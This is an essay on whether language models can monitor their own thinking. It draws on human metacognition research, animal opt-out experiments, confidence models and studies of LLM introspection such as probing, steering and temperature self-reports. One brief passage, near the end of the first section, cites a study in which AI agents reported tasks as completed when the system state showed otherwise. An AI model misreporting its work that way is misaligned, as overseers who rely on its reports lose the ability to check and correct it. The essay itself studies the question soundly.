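# What would justify calling a language model metacognitive

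## What is metacognition, and what in a language model could have it?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A student revising for a biology exam uses it when she judges which pages of her notes she has learned and goes back over the rest. Her thinking about enzymes is first-order because it concerns the subject matter. When she judges that she knows the page on enzymes but not the page on cell division, her thinking is second-order, because it concerns her own learning. Psychologists have studied such judgments experimentally since the 1960s, and since about 2023 AI researchers have also asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make them.

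Researchers disagree about whether language models are metacognitive. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that some studies report reflective behaviour reminiscent of metacognition, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence effectively. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what "metacognition" means.

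### Flavell: knowledge and experience

Psychologists studied metacognition before it had a name. In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and found that those who could not recall an answer could still predict, better than chance, whether they would recognise it later. According to *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), the child psychologist John Flavell coined the terms "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the following decade, by analogy with "metalanguage", which is language about language. In 1979 Flavell defined metacognition broadly as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", including attention, memory and problem-solving.

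*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) restates the four interacting parts of Flavell's model as metacognitive knowledge, metacognitive experience, goals and strategies. Metacognitive knowledge is what the student believes before she opens her notes. She may think she is poor at diagrams, that an essay paper demands more than a multiple-choice test, and that testing herself works better than rereading. Metacognitive experience arises while she works, for example when a page feels hard or a paragraph that seemed clear a minute ago no longer makes sense. The experience prompts her to pick a strategy from those she knows, and the result can change her metacognitive knowledge. If the diagrams go well three evenings running, she may stop believing she is poor at them.

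These two parts draw on different information. The student could have picked up her belief about diagrams from a teacher, and anyone who had read her school reports could share it. Her sense that she hasn't taken in this particular diagram depends on how her own learning is going now. Proust similarly distinguishes concept-based monitoring, which rests on beliefs about one's abilities (including those that come from stereotypes), from experience-based monitoring, which rests on feelings that the task itself produces, such as ease or familiarity. Either kind can mislead. People who reason in a hurry, for instance, often trust an answer because it came to them easily.

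A language model can easily have something like the stored knowledge, because its training text may well include articles on what language models do badly, and it can repeat what they say. It is much harder to tell whether the model also has something like the student's judgment about the page in front of her.

### Nelson and Narens: the loop

Most later work uses the account in *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the work, such as reading a page or searching memory for a term. The meta level holds a model of the object level, which tracks how that work is going. Monitoring carries information up to update this model, and control carries instructions down that make the object level start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control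 to speaking into it. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring as a separate component.

The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Nelson and Narens describe three arrangements that lack something the loop requires, and students can illustrate each one. A student who gives every page ten minutes, no matter how well she is learning it, has control without feedback. Another who knows exactly which pages she hasn't learned, but has no time left to study them, has monitoring without control. When two friends discuss each other's revision, information flows in both directions, but neither is at a meta level relative to the other.

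In the full loop, the student first sets what Nelson and Narens call a norm of study: how well she must learn each page, with an allowance for what she will forget before the exam. She estimates which pages will be hard and plans her time accordingly. After each attempt she makes a *judgment of learning*, a prediction of whether she will be able to recall the page later. She gives the page more time or tries another strategy until the prediction reaches the norm, then moves on. In the exam, a *feeling of knowing* about a term she cannot yet recall helps her decide whether to keep searching for it. When she recalls an answer, her *confidence* in it helps her decide whether to write it down. People's early estimates of difficulty, their judgments of learning and their feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another. "Knowing what you know" is therefore probably several abilities,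 and a test of one may provide little evidence about the others.

A loop can also run on inaccurate information. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled 49 percent of the items. They had monitored their learning and acted on the result, but their monitoring was poor. Nelson and Narens point out that this can happen when a student judges how well she has learned a page immediately after reading it. She may be consulting her short-term memory, which still holds the page, when the exam will depend on long-term memory.

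Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Nelson and Narens's first experiments on feelings of knowing, people gave almost the same judgments when asked again, but those judgments barely predicted which items they would later recognise. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which gives a stable but false image. They concluded that people had not learned the items well enough to have much to monitor.

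Findings like these shaped the method of Nelson and Narens, who treated what people say about their own minds as data to be explained. They studied self-reports as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts, rather than trusting the view as early astronomers did. The method suits research on language models just as well. A self-report can be wrong in places and still be worth studying, particularly if the person goes on to act on it.

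### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Finland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Helsinki". That probability is one candidate for a *confidence signal*, a quantity that tracks how likely the model's answer is to be correct. It is a rough signal, because a token can also have a low probability when there are many ways to phrase the same answer.

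Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of *layers*. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the process as one of repeated addition. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the *hidden state* after layer k, and Fₖ is that layer's computation, which also uses earlier tokens in the text. Later layers can therefore use information that earlier layers put in the hidden state. The model converts the last hidden state into the probabilities. A meta level within a single run of the network would have to be a part of this computation that carries information about how another part is going.

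Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a body of text, often trillions of tokens long, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, human ratings of its replies, and rewards for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Training can explain why a model writes a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this", because the pretraining text is full of people expressing doubt and post-training can reward or discourage the habit. The sentence alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has monitored anything.

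Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can build on its earlier steps much as the student can look back at her rough work. Sometimes a model writes something like "wait, that can't be right" and then corrects itself. This looks like monitoring followed by control, and it may be. But as van Duijn and colleagues point out, the model may instead have reached its answer by some internal shortcut, with the written reasoning playing no part.

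### Looking inside

Text alone leaves this open, so researchers examine hidden states directly. One common tool is the *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that in effect takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Suppose a researcher collects a model's hidden states on several thousand questions, labels each by whether the model's answer was right, and trains a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the hidden states contain information about correctness.

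Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to do the task itself instead of detecting something the model has computed, which is a reason to keep probes simple. They also caution that the model may not use the information a probe finds. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the researcher would then be doing the monitoring, and the model would have no loop of monitoring and control.

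*Steering* addresses this second problem. The researcher picks a direction in the space of hidden states, for example the one that her probe uses to separate right answers from wrong ones, and adds it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. If a push towards "wrong" makes the model decline questions it would otherwise have answered, she has evidence that this information affects its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but there is less of it. Van Duijn and colleagues call the causal evidence on models' self-knowledge sparse, partly because the method requires access to a model's internals, which restricts most researchers to small models.

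It also matters whether the model or a larger system is under study. Much of what people now use is a model inside a *harness*, a program that writes prompts for the model, stores its results, connects it to tools and controls when it is called again. In a method called Self-Refine, the harness prompts a model for a draft, then prompts the same model to comment on the draft and then to revise it. Van Duijn and colleagues leave it open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting. But if the harness determines when to check and when to stop, much of the control belongs to the harness, just as a student whose tutor tells her when to retest herself has handed over part of the regulation of her learning. The combined system may therefore count as metacognitive even if the model alone does not.

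### Loose uses of the word

AI researchers apply "metacognition" to all of this and more, and many treat confidence scores as evidence of it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) discusses both the confidence a model states in words, such as "I'm 70% sure", and the confidence researchers read off its token probabilities. Such scores are *calibrated* if, for example, answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, but a model could achieve it without monitoring itself. A model that gets 70% of geography questions right and attaches "70%" to every one is perfectly calibrated on geography, even though its score depends only on the topic. The score also doesn't show whether the model does anything differently when its confidence is low.

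Liu and colleagues observe that the word "metacognition" is also often used when a model merely reflects on an output and tries again, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. Among their examples is a "meta-reasoning" framework by Zeng and colleagues, which instructs models to judge whether a solution is correct, find the faulty step and explain the error. This takes real skill, like a teacher's in marking homework, but a model can apply it equally well to somebody else's solution and needs only the finished text. The student's judgment about her notes was different because it concerned her own learning, which nobody could have determined by reading the notes.

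Sometimes the word describes a plan. Oh and Gobet turn Flavell's and Nelson and Narens's theories into algorithms that would make a model assess a task before attempting it, but they say they have not tested the proposal. Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection" is at the stricter end of Liu and colleagues' list. It requires a model to keep up its performance by changing strategy when the demands of a task change, and to show observable signs that it has done so.

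With usage this varied, the sensible course is the one that van Duijn and colleagues take: to ask of each finding what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result changes what the model does next. (Philosophers add a further dispute, over whether a metacognitive system must represent its own states or only use them.)

### Why the label matters

Calling a model metacognitive suggests that its statements about itself carry information, and people act on such statements. Steyvers and Peters report that users rely heavily on how a model words its uncertainty, but models seem unlikely to express any. They suggest that training may be the cause, because it fits models to the preferences of human raters, who tend to rate answers lower when they express doubt. People who know little about a subject may be the most easily misled, because they have to judge answers by superficial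 features such as length or the absence of hedging.

Researchers also hope for substantial benefits from metacognitive models. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system that replies "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, and so sends the case to a doctor. They also suggest that we might learn about a model's beliefs and goals by asking it instead of laboriously analyzing its internals. Both ideas depend on something in the model connecting the report to the state it describes.

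That connection can fail in ordinary work. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported tasks as completed when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. A supervisor who assumed those reports came from self-monitoring would have had no reason to check.

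## What did research on people and animals show about proving metacognition?

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own work. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people wrongly explained their own choices. In the best known, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

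Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation fall back on everyday theories about why people prefer one thing to another. A shopper who believes that good stockings have a fine knit will say that she liked the knit. In some of the experiments, outsiders who knew only a description of the situation named the same influences as the participants did. An explanation that an outsider could have given is poor evidence that the speaker looked inward.

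Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and then asked them to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Most people missed the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

People may still know some things about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the contents of the mind, such as a feeling or a plan, from the processes that produce them, and doubted only people's knowledge of the processes. Wilson later conceded that even those doubts were too strong.

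Judgments of learning look more promising, because they often do predict what a person will recall. But in 1997 the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that these are inferences too. On his account, a student judges from cues, such as whether two words obviously belong together, how often she has studied them, and how familiar they feel, because she can't read off the strength of a memory directly. People usually do remember better when these cues are present, so her judgments usually beat chance. Her judgments go wrong when a cue doesn't reflect how well she will remember. Beran and Friedlein, in *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, describe an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people judged words in large print to be better learned, although they recalled them no better. Rhesus monkeys make a similar mistake, betting more on their memory of images that are easier to see.

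So a student's inference can be metacognitive if it uses information that only she has, such as how quickly the word came back to her, rather than information anyone can see, such as the size of the print.

### Animals that can decline a test

Animals can't explain themselves, so researchers had to find evidence of metacognition in the animals' behaviour. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) sets out the minimum evidence required. The animal must do a task that researchers can score and at which it sometimes fails. It must also show a second behaviour, such as skipping a question, and researchers must show that it skips the questions it would have got wrong.

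A bottlenose dolphin met this standard in 1995, in an experiment by the psychologist David Smith and colleagues. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after the lowest tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz and became hard to tell apart.

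It is tempting to say that the dolphin knew when it was unsure. Hampton gives three other explanations:

- The dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom earn a reward, and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one. The pitch of the tone would then be a surface cue.
- It may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it caught itself hesitating. Animals waver when they don't know what to do, and an observer could see the wavering too.
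- The three paddles were available together. With no strong pull towards either of the first two, the dolphin may simply have been more likely to end up at the third.

Later experiments ruled out some of these explanations. In 1998 Smith and colleagues showed two monkeys lists of four shapes, drawn from a pool of 101, and then asked whether a single shape had been on the list. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items best, and these two declined more tests on the middle items. Nothing on the screen during the test showed where in the list a shape had been, so a surface cue could not explain the result, but hesitation still could. One of the monkeys, Baker, was very accurate at recognising that a shape had not been on the list, yet he declined those tests most. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on them.

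Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys answer first, then bet a large or small number of video tokens on being right, before any feedback. The monkeys bet more after correct answers, and kept doing so when the researchers switched them from a perceptual task to a memory task. Competition between responses can't explain this, because the monkeys had already answered when they bet. But they also took longer over their wrong answers, so they could have based their bets on how quickly they had answered.

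In Hampton's own experiment, from 2001, two rhesus monkeys each studied an image, waited through a delay, and then chose whether to take a memory test they had not yet seen. Picking out the right image earned a favourite food, while declining the test always earned a less desirable one. On some trials Hampton gave them no choice, and the monkeys did worse on these tests than on the ones they had accepted. This is what one would expect if they had been declining tests when they had forgotten the image.

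The test images had not yet appeared when the monkeys chose, so they had nothing to hesitate over and no competing answer to give. The images were also new each day, which ruled out learned associations with particular pictures. Hampton then manipulated the monkeys' memory. They declined the test more often when he lengthened the delay, and overwhelmingly declined it when he had shown them no image at all. He tentatively concluded, by elimination, that they were most likely consulting their memory.

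### What a simpler model can reproduce

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, writes that Hampton's design came to be considered the gold standard. Crystal and Allison Foote had adapted it for rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining the test earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was of medium length, and on these hard trials they were less accurate when forced to take the test than when they chose to take it.

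Crystal has since come to doubt that this shows metacognition, because of a model that Smith's group published in 2008. In the model, each response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. Suppose a rat hears a noise of about four seconds. Its impression of the length varies a little from trial to trial. The "short" response is strong when the noise seems clearly short, but both "short" and "long" are weak when it seems middling. Declining always brings some reward, so it keeps the same modest strength, and the rat declines when the other two responses are weaker.

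This is enough to produce both of Crystal's results, although the calculation never refers to what the animal knows. The simulated animal declines mostly on hard trials. It is also more accurate on the tests it accepts, because it has declined the trials where its impression was ambiguous and it would often have guessed wrong.

The same model explains the choices of Hampton's monkeys if the strength of the "take the test" response depends on a memory trace that fades with time. The trace is weak after a long delay and absent when no image was shown, so in both cases the "decline" response is stronger.

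Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) reply in *Animal Metacognition* that associative learning explains some of the most important results poorly. In experiments from 2006, for example, researchers delayed the rewards and scrambled their order so that the animals could not easily tell which response had earned which reward. Crystal argues that the response-strength model can also explain these results. Hampton (2019) still holds that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection.

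Crystal's point is only that metacognition isn't needed to explain the data, because a model without it fits them. The animals may still have it. Accepting the model also means accepting that Hampton's controls excluded the cues an outsider could use, since the model relies on a fading memory trace inside the monkey, where no observer can see it. The controls didn't establish whether the monkey represents its memory as weak or whether a weak memory simply has less effect on what it does.

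### Carruthers and Proust

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended this second reading in *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008). He argued that beliefs and desires of varying strength are enough to explain the behavior. For example, a monkey that has to classify a pattern of dots as dense or sparse might weakly believe that it is dense and about as weakly believe that it is sparse. The monkey also wants food, dislikes the pause that follows a mistake, and has learned that a third response avoids the pause. Together, these states make the third response the most attractive. They are all first-order, because they are about dots, food and pauses. If the monkey also feels uneasy, it can be uneasy about its situation without thinking about its own beliefs.

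Joëlle Proust agrees that the monkey needn't have any thought about its beliefs, but denies that metacognition requires one. On her view, metacognition evaluates a mental process, and it can do so without describing that process. The student may stop trying to recall a term because the search feels hopeless, without ever thinking "my memory of this term is weak". The student's feeling is still about how the search is going, and it guides what she does next.

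Researchers on animals often call this *procedural* metacognition, as opposed to *declarative* metacognition, which requires explicit representation. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* explains that many researchers think both kinds must start from cues the animal generates internally. Wavering is hard to classify because the animal feels it and an observer can see it. People's wavering contributes to their own reports of confidence and difficulty, so an experiment that excludes every visible cue may also exclude part of what ordinary metacognition depends on.

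Carruthers and Proust could therefore agree on nearly everything that caused a monkey to decline a test. Part of their dispute is about which causes should be called metacognitive. The rest is the factual question of whether the monkey's uncertainty is only a weak belief about the dots or also a measure of how well it is processing them. More tests of the same kind were unlikely to settle that question.

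### Recordings from neurons

In a 2008 study, Adam Kepecs and colleagues gave rats a mixture of two odours. The rats went to a port on the left or right depending on which odour was stronger, then waited to find out whether they had earned a reward. During the wait, the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

Some neurons fired more when the rat had chosen wrongly, even though it had received no feedback. The firing differed between right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so the neurons were not just tracking how difficult the mixture was. In another test, the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and their willingness to do so followed the pattern the confidence model predicted. These results were evidence that the rats had an internal signal of how a particular choice was likely to turn out, with information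 that the odours alone did not provide.

Kepecs and colleagues could explain the signal by the distance between the rat's impression of the mixture and the boundary between "left" and "right". The rat uses the same information to choose, so the signal wasn't yet evidence of a second-order process. More recent recordings from monkeys also suggest that confidence can come from the information used to choose. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons thought to accumulate the evidence for a choice also carry information, shortly before the monkey responds, about whether the choice is right.

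Other researchers have interfered with neurons, much as steering interferes with a model's hidden states. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) cites an experiment in which Komura and colleagues temporarily silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys opted out more often, a sign of lower confidence, but their judgments were as accurate as before.

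### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw's main contribution is working out what different mechanisms predict. In their example, dots move left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The observer receives a noisy internal sample x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ². She answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that her answer is correct, given the information she has.

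In the *first-order* model, the sample that produced the answer also produces the confidence. If left and right are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

With σ = 1, a sample of 1 gives a confidence of 88 percent and a sample of 0.05 gives about 52 percent. Confidence can't fall below 50 percent, because the observer answers "left" whenever the evidence favours "left".

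In the *post-decisional* model, more evidence arrives after the answer, and she adds it to the first sample. Suppose she answered "right" on a sample of 0.05, and a second sample of −1.5 follows. The total is now −1.45, which strongly favors left, so her confidence in "right" drops to about 5 percent and she detects her own error.

The *second-order* model has two separate but correlated samples, one for the decision and one for confidence. The part of the system that computes confidence can't see the decision sample. It has its own sample, it knows which answer was given, and it has some idea of how reliable each sample is. It then works out how probable each direction is:

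P(d | x_conf, a) ∝ P(d | x_conf) × P(a | x_conf, d)

x_conf is the confidence sample and a is the answer. The first term on the right is the evidence about the dots' direction from the confidence sample. The second is how likely the decision system would be to give answer a if the dots were moving in direction d. Fleming and Daw point out that a person would use the same calculation to judge somebody else's answer.

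The models differ in what they can produce:

| Pattern in behaviour | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises with stronger evidence on correct answers and falls on errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence below 50 percent, so that errors can be detected | No | Yes | Yes |
| The act of answering changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

The neurons in Kepecs's study showed a version of the pattern in the first row. A first-order model produces this pattern too, even though it looks like self-knowledge. When the dots move strongly to the left, a person will answer "right" only if noise pushes her sample just past zero, and a sample close to zero means low confidence.

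People are good at detecting their own errors, which rules out the simplest first-order model. In quick laboratory tasks, they often signal a mistake almost as soon as they make it. In the second-order model, error detection works best when the confidence sample is precise and only loosely correlated with the decision sample. If the two samples are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the model reduces to the first-order one, because both samples then contain the same errors.

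But catching an error doesn't show which of the other two models is right, since fresh evidence could also reveal the error. Only the last row of the table distinguishes them. In the second-order model, the answer itself provides information about a sample that the monitor has no access to. Even when the confidence sample is zero, confidence in Fleming and Daw's simulation is about 70 percent, because the calculation takes into account that the system's answers are usually right. Fleming and Daw therefore predict that confidence ratings will separate right from wrong answers better when people give them after answering than before, and that the later ratings will be lower overall.

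Siedlecka and colleagues had tested something very similar, asking people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better when people reported it after answering. It was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which information about people's own actions improved their metacognition, although overall confidence fell in only one experiment. (Such comparisons need a measure that accounts for task difficulty, such as the meta-d′ that Fleming and Lau (2014) recommend in *How to measure metacognition*.) Fleming and Daw don't claim that people always compute confidence this way. They note that even in a post-decisional system, a person's answer can become informative if she forgets some of the earlier evidence.

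### Designing a test for a language model

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws on this history to set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is that the report comes from a representation of another representation. Neither condition guarantees the other. Hampton's monkeys may have had privileged access to a memory trace without representing it as a memory. Fleming and Daw's monitor makes a second-order inference, but it could make the same inference about someone else.

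A test for privileged access must compare the model with an outside observer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. Researchers can train a separate predictor that is given only the question. If it predicts the model's errors as well as the model's own confidence does, that confidence may depend only on features of the question, such as its length or topic, just as the dolphin's responses might have depended only on pitch.

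Learned responses are harder to rule out in a language model than in a monkey. Hampton knew what his monkeys had seen and what had earned them food. Few outside researchers know what a commercial model's post-training rewarded, and it may well have rewarded "I'm not sure" on questions just like the ones in the test. It helps to change the questions' subject and wording and the reward for declining, without retraining the model, and see whether the behaviour carries over. Researchers have adapted the option to decline, used in the animal tests, into a delegation game for language models.

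Even a language model that passes on new material may be using a first-order process, so the test has to include a case where the rival accounts predict different results. Error correction only partly meets this requirement. When a language model notices a mistake in a solution it has written out, the simplest first-order account fails, but the language model has also had a second look at the problem with its own working in front of it, which is close to the post-decisional model. Researchers can check whether another language model also catches the mistake when it reads the same working.

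Accurate self-reports don't prove metacognition by themselves. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes some threshold. The program could be right nearly every time without representing anything about its own states. To distinguish it from a system that really monitors itself, researchers have to find out how the system produces its reports.

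A researcher with access to a model's parameters can record every hidden state, whereas Kepecs and colleagues could record only a small sample of a rat's neurons. She could also use steering to repeat the pulvinar experiment, by suppressing a candidate confidence signal and checking whether the model declines different questions while answering just as accurately as before.

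## Must a metacognitive system represent its own states, or only use them?

Suppose a researcher runs that experiment and finds that when she suppresses a signal in a model's hidden states, the model stops declining the questions it is likely to get wrong, but its answers are as accurate as before when it has to answer. She has shown that the model uses a state that varies with its chance of being right. On Proust's view, that could be enough for metacognition. A stricter critic would ask whether the state is *about* the model's own processing. It might only be a weak association between the question and an answer, which makes declining more likely.

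Language model researchers mostly discuss this problem as introspection, which means finding out about one's own current mental states and corresponds to the monitoring half of metacognition. Some definitions of introspection are so lenient that a chatbot can satisfy them by rereading its own sentence, and others are so strict that people might not.

### The lightweight account

The most lenient definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. The model's access doesn't have to be direct, and others may be able to learn the same thing in the same way.

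The causal condition excludes many self-descriptions. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Other parts were less absurd. For example, the rhyme scheme of the opening lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work, so they don't count the description as introspection.

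Their positive example is about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software selects each token. At a low temperature it nearly always selects the most probable tokens, and at a high temperature it selects improbable ones more often. People have no such setting, so a model can't report its temperature by copying what people say about themselves. It also can't have memorised the value in training, because the user chooses the temperature for each conversation.

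When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro directly for its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". It was sometimes wrong, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often. They wanted a case with clear causes, in which the temperature affected the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to its answer.

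They suggest that a model could judge its uncertainty in a similar way, by drafting several answers out of the user's sight and checking how well they agree. The resulting report could be very useful. The method would also resemble how some philosophers think people work out their own states of mind, by inferring them from their behaviour.

Comșa and Shanahan consider the objection that anyone could give the conversation to a different model, which would carry on as if it had written the first half. They reply that they kept the sentence and the judgment about it within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. This ensures that the same model wrote both, but it gives that model no advantage in judging the sentence, since another model could read it equally well.

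### Doing better than an outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight account with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He reads it and says that he has a fever. The lightweight account would count his report as introspection because it is accurate and his fever caused it, even though anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

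Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Introspection can still be wrong, as long as it is more reliable than those alternatives. They include the comparison because, if an outsider could learn just as much about a model with the same effort, people would gain nothing by asking the model.

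Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at settings from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, even when the setting was the opposite. The models also judged each other's sentences. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. Their answers reflected how the sentence sounded, which depended mostly on what the prompt had asked for.

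So the example fails the stricter test, and for these models it barely passes the lenient one, because the temperature affected the report so little. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or better models may be able to introspect.

Definitions of privileged access differ in what they allow an outside observer to do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access by comparison with an observer who sees only the model's input and output text. Song and colleagues allow the observer any method that takes a similar amount of compute, which could include reading the model's hidden states. If a linear probe that takes little compute can detect a model's uncertainty, the model might have privileged access to that uncertainty under the first definition but not the second.

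It also matters how much of the model's behaviour the outsider sees. Singh and colleagues discuss a study by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to weigh features such as size or price when choosing between products, and later reported those weights fairly accurately. An outsider who saw only the conversation containing the report could not have worked out the weights, but one who could request thousands of choices from the model could have estimated them. A claim of privileged access is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outsider the model is being compared with.

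### Zakharova's objections

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova gives three further reasons to reject the lightweight account. She directs them at Comșa and Shanahan, and at the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets the information guide its behaviour.

Zakharova's first objection is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who lasts from beginning to end. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she points out that a chatbot handles each turn of a conversation as a separate event, possibly in a different data centre. Only the transcript connects the turns. A person's earlier beliefs and memories, by contrast, help produce later ones. She compares the chatbot's use of "I" to the diary of a fictional character, which can be full of introspection although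 nobody is there to introspect.

Zakharova accepts that some readers will think a subject could introspect even if it existed only for one run of the network. This possibility matters a lot for metacognition, because a model might estimate its chance of being right within a single response, just as a student who will forget the whole evening by morning can still tell that she is unsure of an answer. The lack of a lasting subject is a more serious problem for claims about what a model has believed or wanted over time.

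Zakharova also argues that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being reported. As the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, a person who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Zakharova asks us to imagine someone who writes a paragraph about elephants, then decides from its muddled style that the writer must have been anxious. He may be right, but he could have judged a stranger's paragraph in the same way. Gemini's judgment of its temperature has the same weakness, because the sentence it relied on could have come from any model.

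This is a good objection to self-reports based on finished text. It is weaker against a report based on a hidden state, if the model can access only its own hidden states. In practice, then, the strength of the objection depends on whether the model has privileged access.

Her last objection is that monitoring and regulation are everywhere. In a house with smart heating, thermostats measure each room's temperature, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. Nobody would say that the thermostats introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a room's temperature isn't a mental state. Zakharova answers that the mechanism could be the same in both cases, so their account doesn't explain what is special about introspection.

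The comparison is imperfect because the thermostats monitor the house, not their own processing. But one could easily build a heating system that checked whether its sensors were reliable and ignored the faulty ones. It would monitor and control its own workings, yet most people would still hesitate to call it introspective, and they would need to explain what it lacks.

### Why privileged access may not be enough

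Singh and colleagues argue that the system must represent its own states *as* its own states. They agree with Song and colleagues that introspection requires privileged access, but deny that such access is sufficient. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including tasks that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. When a model labels a film review "positive", it relies on a hidden state that represents the review's sentiment. Nobody concludes that the model is introspecting, because the hidden state is about the review.

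Privileged access might even be easy to achieve. Some studies have found that models can explain their own hidden states better than other models can explain them. Singh and colleagues point out that this follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own hidden states, while another model would first have to learn to translate them.

A model could also predict its own behaviour by simulating it. If asked whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. Its prediction might be more accurate than an outsider's, but the model would have learned something about its answer without representing the process that produced it.

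Singh and colleagues explain what they think is missing by comparing two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values stored in its memory, for example by adding two of them. A *reflective* program can also get a description of those values, such as their data type, and act on it. Language models use their hidden states, but it is an open question whether they also have something like descriptions of those states.

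It is hard to tell from the outside what a system is detecting. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that reports altered activations whenever a hidden state grows large. Alteration and large size usually occur together, so to separate them a researcher could look for large hidden states that nobody has altered, and for hidden states that somebody has altered without making them large. If the program reports an alteration only in the first kind of case, it is detecting size.

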